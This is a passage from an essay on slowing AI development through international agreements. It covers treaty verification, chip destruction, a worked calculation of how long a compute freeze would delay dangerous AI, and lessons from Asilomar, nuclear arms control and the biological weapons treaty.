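Dan Hendrycks and colleagues base a proposal on the last row of the table, in the hope that the threat of sabotage will stop countries from racing. Carlsmith considers this dangerously unstable, but he thinks even a friendly treaty might need some threat behind it, since a country could expel the inspectors and restart its computers. Governments could create that threat by putting approved data centres where the other side could destroy them. Few legislatures seem likely to vote for this, although nuclear powers have lived with a similar vulnerability for decades.

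A simpler agreement would require each country to destroy a large share of its chips. Inspectors can confirm that a chip has been destroyed more easily than they can work out what a running chip is computing, but they would still need a good estimate of how many chips each country had.

A treaty that allows progress to resume also needs a body to approve new models. If Chinese officials sit on the body that examines an American model, the US government will expect the model's secrets to reach China, where they would help any illegal project that inspectors had missed. The countries could share their methods openly, but the leader would lose its advantage. They could instead use AI systems to check models without revealing how those models work, though nobody has shown that two hostile governments would accept this.

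Work on these problems has barely started. IFP, a Washington think tank, examined the July letter from AI employees and recommended that countries' AI institutes work together on technical methods of verification. The American institute would have to do this on $10 million a year. Grace's 2022 complaint that people dismiss slowing AI as too ambitious still seems to hold, given how little is spent on verification.

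### How much time a freeze on compute would buy

Suppose governments can freeze the amount of compute in the largest training runs but can't stop research on methods. Each year before the freeze, compute grows by a factor of *c* and better methods make each unit of compute *a* times as useful. Effective compute, which is the amount of compute multiplied by the usefulness of each unit, therefore grows by a factor of *c* × *a* each year.

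If developers would have reached a dangerous level in *T* years, effective compute has to grow by (*c* × *a*)^*T* to get there. After the freeze it grows only by *a* each year, so the new date is

*T* × (ln *c* + ln *a*) / ln *a* years away.

Suppose a danger is two years off, with compute growing fivefold a year and efficiency threefold. Effective compute must then grow 225-fold (15 × 15) to reach it. If compute were frozen, better methods alone would take about 4.9 years to achieve that, so the freeze would delay the danger by almost three years. If efficiency had been growing sixfold a year, effective compute would have to grow 900-fold (30 × 30), and better methods alone would take about 3.8 years.

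The formula assumes that everyone obeys the freeze and that danger depends only on effective compute. It also assumes that researchers can keep improving their methods without more compute, and that AI doesn't speed up their work. Changing either of the last two assumptions has a large effect. All four rows below start with compute growing fivefold a year and a danger two years away.

| Yearly efficiency gain before the freeze | Yearly gain after it | New date |
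|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 3 times | 4.9 years |
| 6 times | 6 times | 3.8 years |
| 3 times | 6 times, because AI speeds up research | 3.0 years |
| 3 times | 1.5 times, because researchers lack chips for experiments | 13.4 years |

Ho and colleagues' central estimate works out to a gain of about 2.8 times a year, close to the first row. That estimate may now be too low, because they measured progress before AI systems did much of the research. Recursive self-improvement would make the third row more realistic, and could make even three years optimistic.

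The table also shows why governments might limit the compute that companies use for research. felipecalerof recommends this in *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* instead of relying on data centre bans or six-month pauses in training. Companies could keep serving customers while their researchers ran fewer experiments. But inspectors would need to tell the two uses apart, and the same chips can do both.

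Governments could instead tighten the cap as methods improve. With efficiency tripling every year, they would have to cut the permitted compute by two-thirds each year to keep effective compute constant. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's proposed limit of 10^24 operations would fall to about 10^23 after two years, and inspectors would have to look for much smaller projects.

Carlsmith guesses that a large coalition of countries could be reasonably confident of preventing catastrophic AI for a few years, perhaps somewhat longer, but he is much less hopeful about a pause lasting decades. The calculation supports both judgments, provided that automated research doesn't take off first.

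### Asilomar and arms control

The best-known case of scientists restraining themselves is the pause in some recombinant DNA research, which combines genes from different organisms. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked researchers to postpone certain experiments because no one knew whether altered bacteria could spread disease. Researchers generally complied. In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could resume under precautions matched to each experiment's risk. The US National Institutes of Health issued guidelines the next year.

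Asilomar is encouraging because the scientists paused their research before anyone had been hurt and found a way to resume it. But they were mostly academics with little money at stake, the pause lasted only seven months, and the agency that wrote the rules also funded much of the research. An AI company that pauses can lose billions of dollars to a competitor, and no single funder can cut off the whole industry.

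Nuclear arms control is a closer match for a race between rival states. The United States and the Soviet Union distrusted each other at least as much as the United States and China do now, yet in 1972 they agreed to freeze their numbers of long-range missile launchers, which each side could count by satellite. A 1987 treaty let each side inspect the other's missile sites. The world's stock of nuclear warheads has fallen from about 70,000 in the mid-1980s to about 12,000.

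The 1972 freeze also had a loophole, because it capped launchers but not the number of warheads on each missile. Both countries fitted more warheads, and their arsenals kept growing. A cap on chips would fail in much the same way if it left developers free to improve their methods.

AI chips resemble the enriched uranium in a bomb, since both come from a few large, expensive plants that inspectors can visit. But the number of chips needed for a given AI capability halves every eight months, unlike the amount of uranium needed for a bomb. Governments also gave up much less by limiting nuclear warheads, because companies can't sell those to millions of customers. And a country with a few hundred warheads could still deter an attack by one with thousands, which made it safer to accept a limit. Accepting a limit on AI would seem riskier to a government that expects the first superintelligence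 to dominate all others.

Research on AI methods is more like research on biological weapons. A treaty that took effect in 1975 banned those weapons but did not provide for inspections. The Soviet Union signed it, then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history, which employed tens of thousands of people. Russia admitted this only in 1992. A secret AI programme of that size might be easier for inspectors to detect, because it would need many chips.
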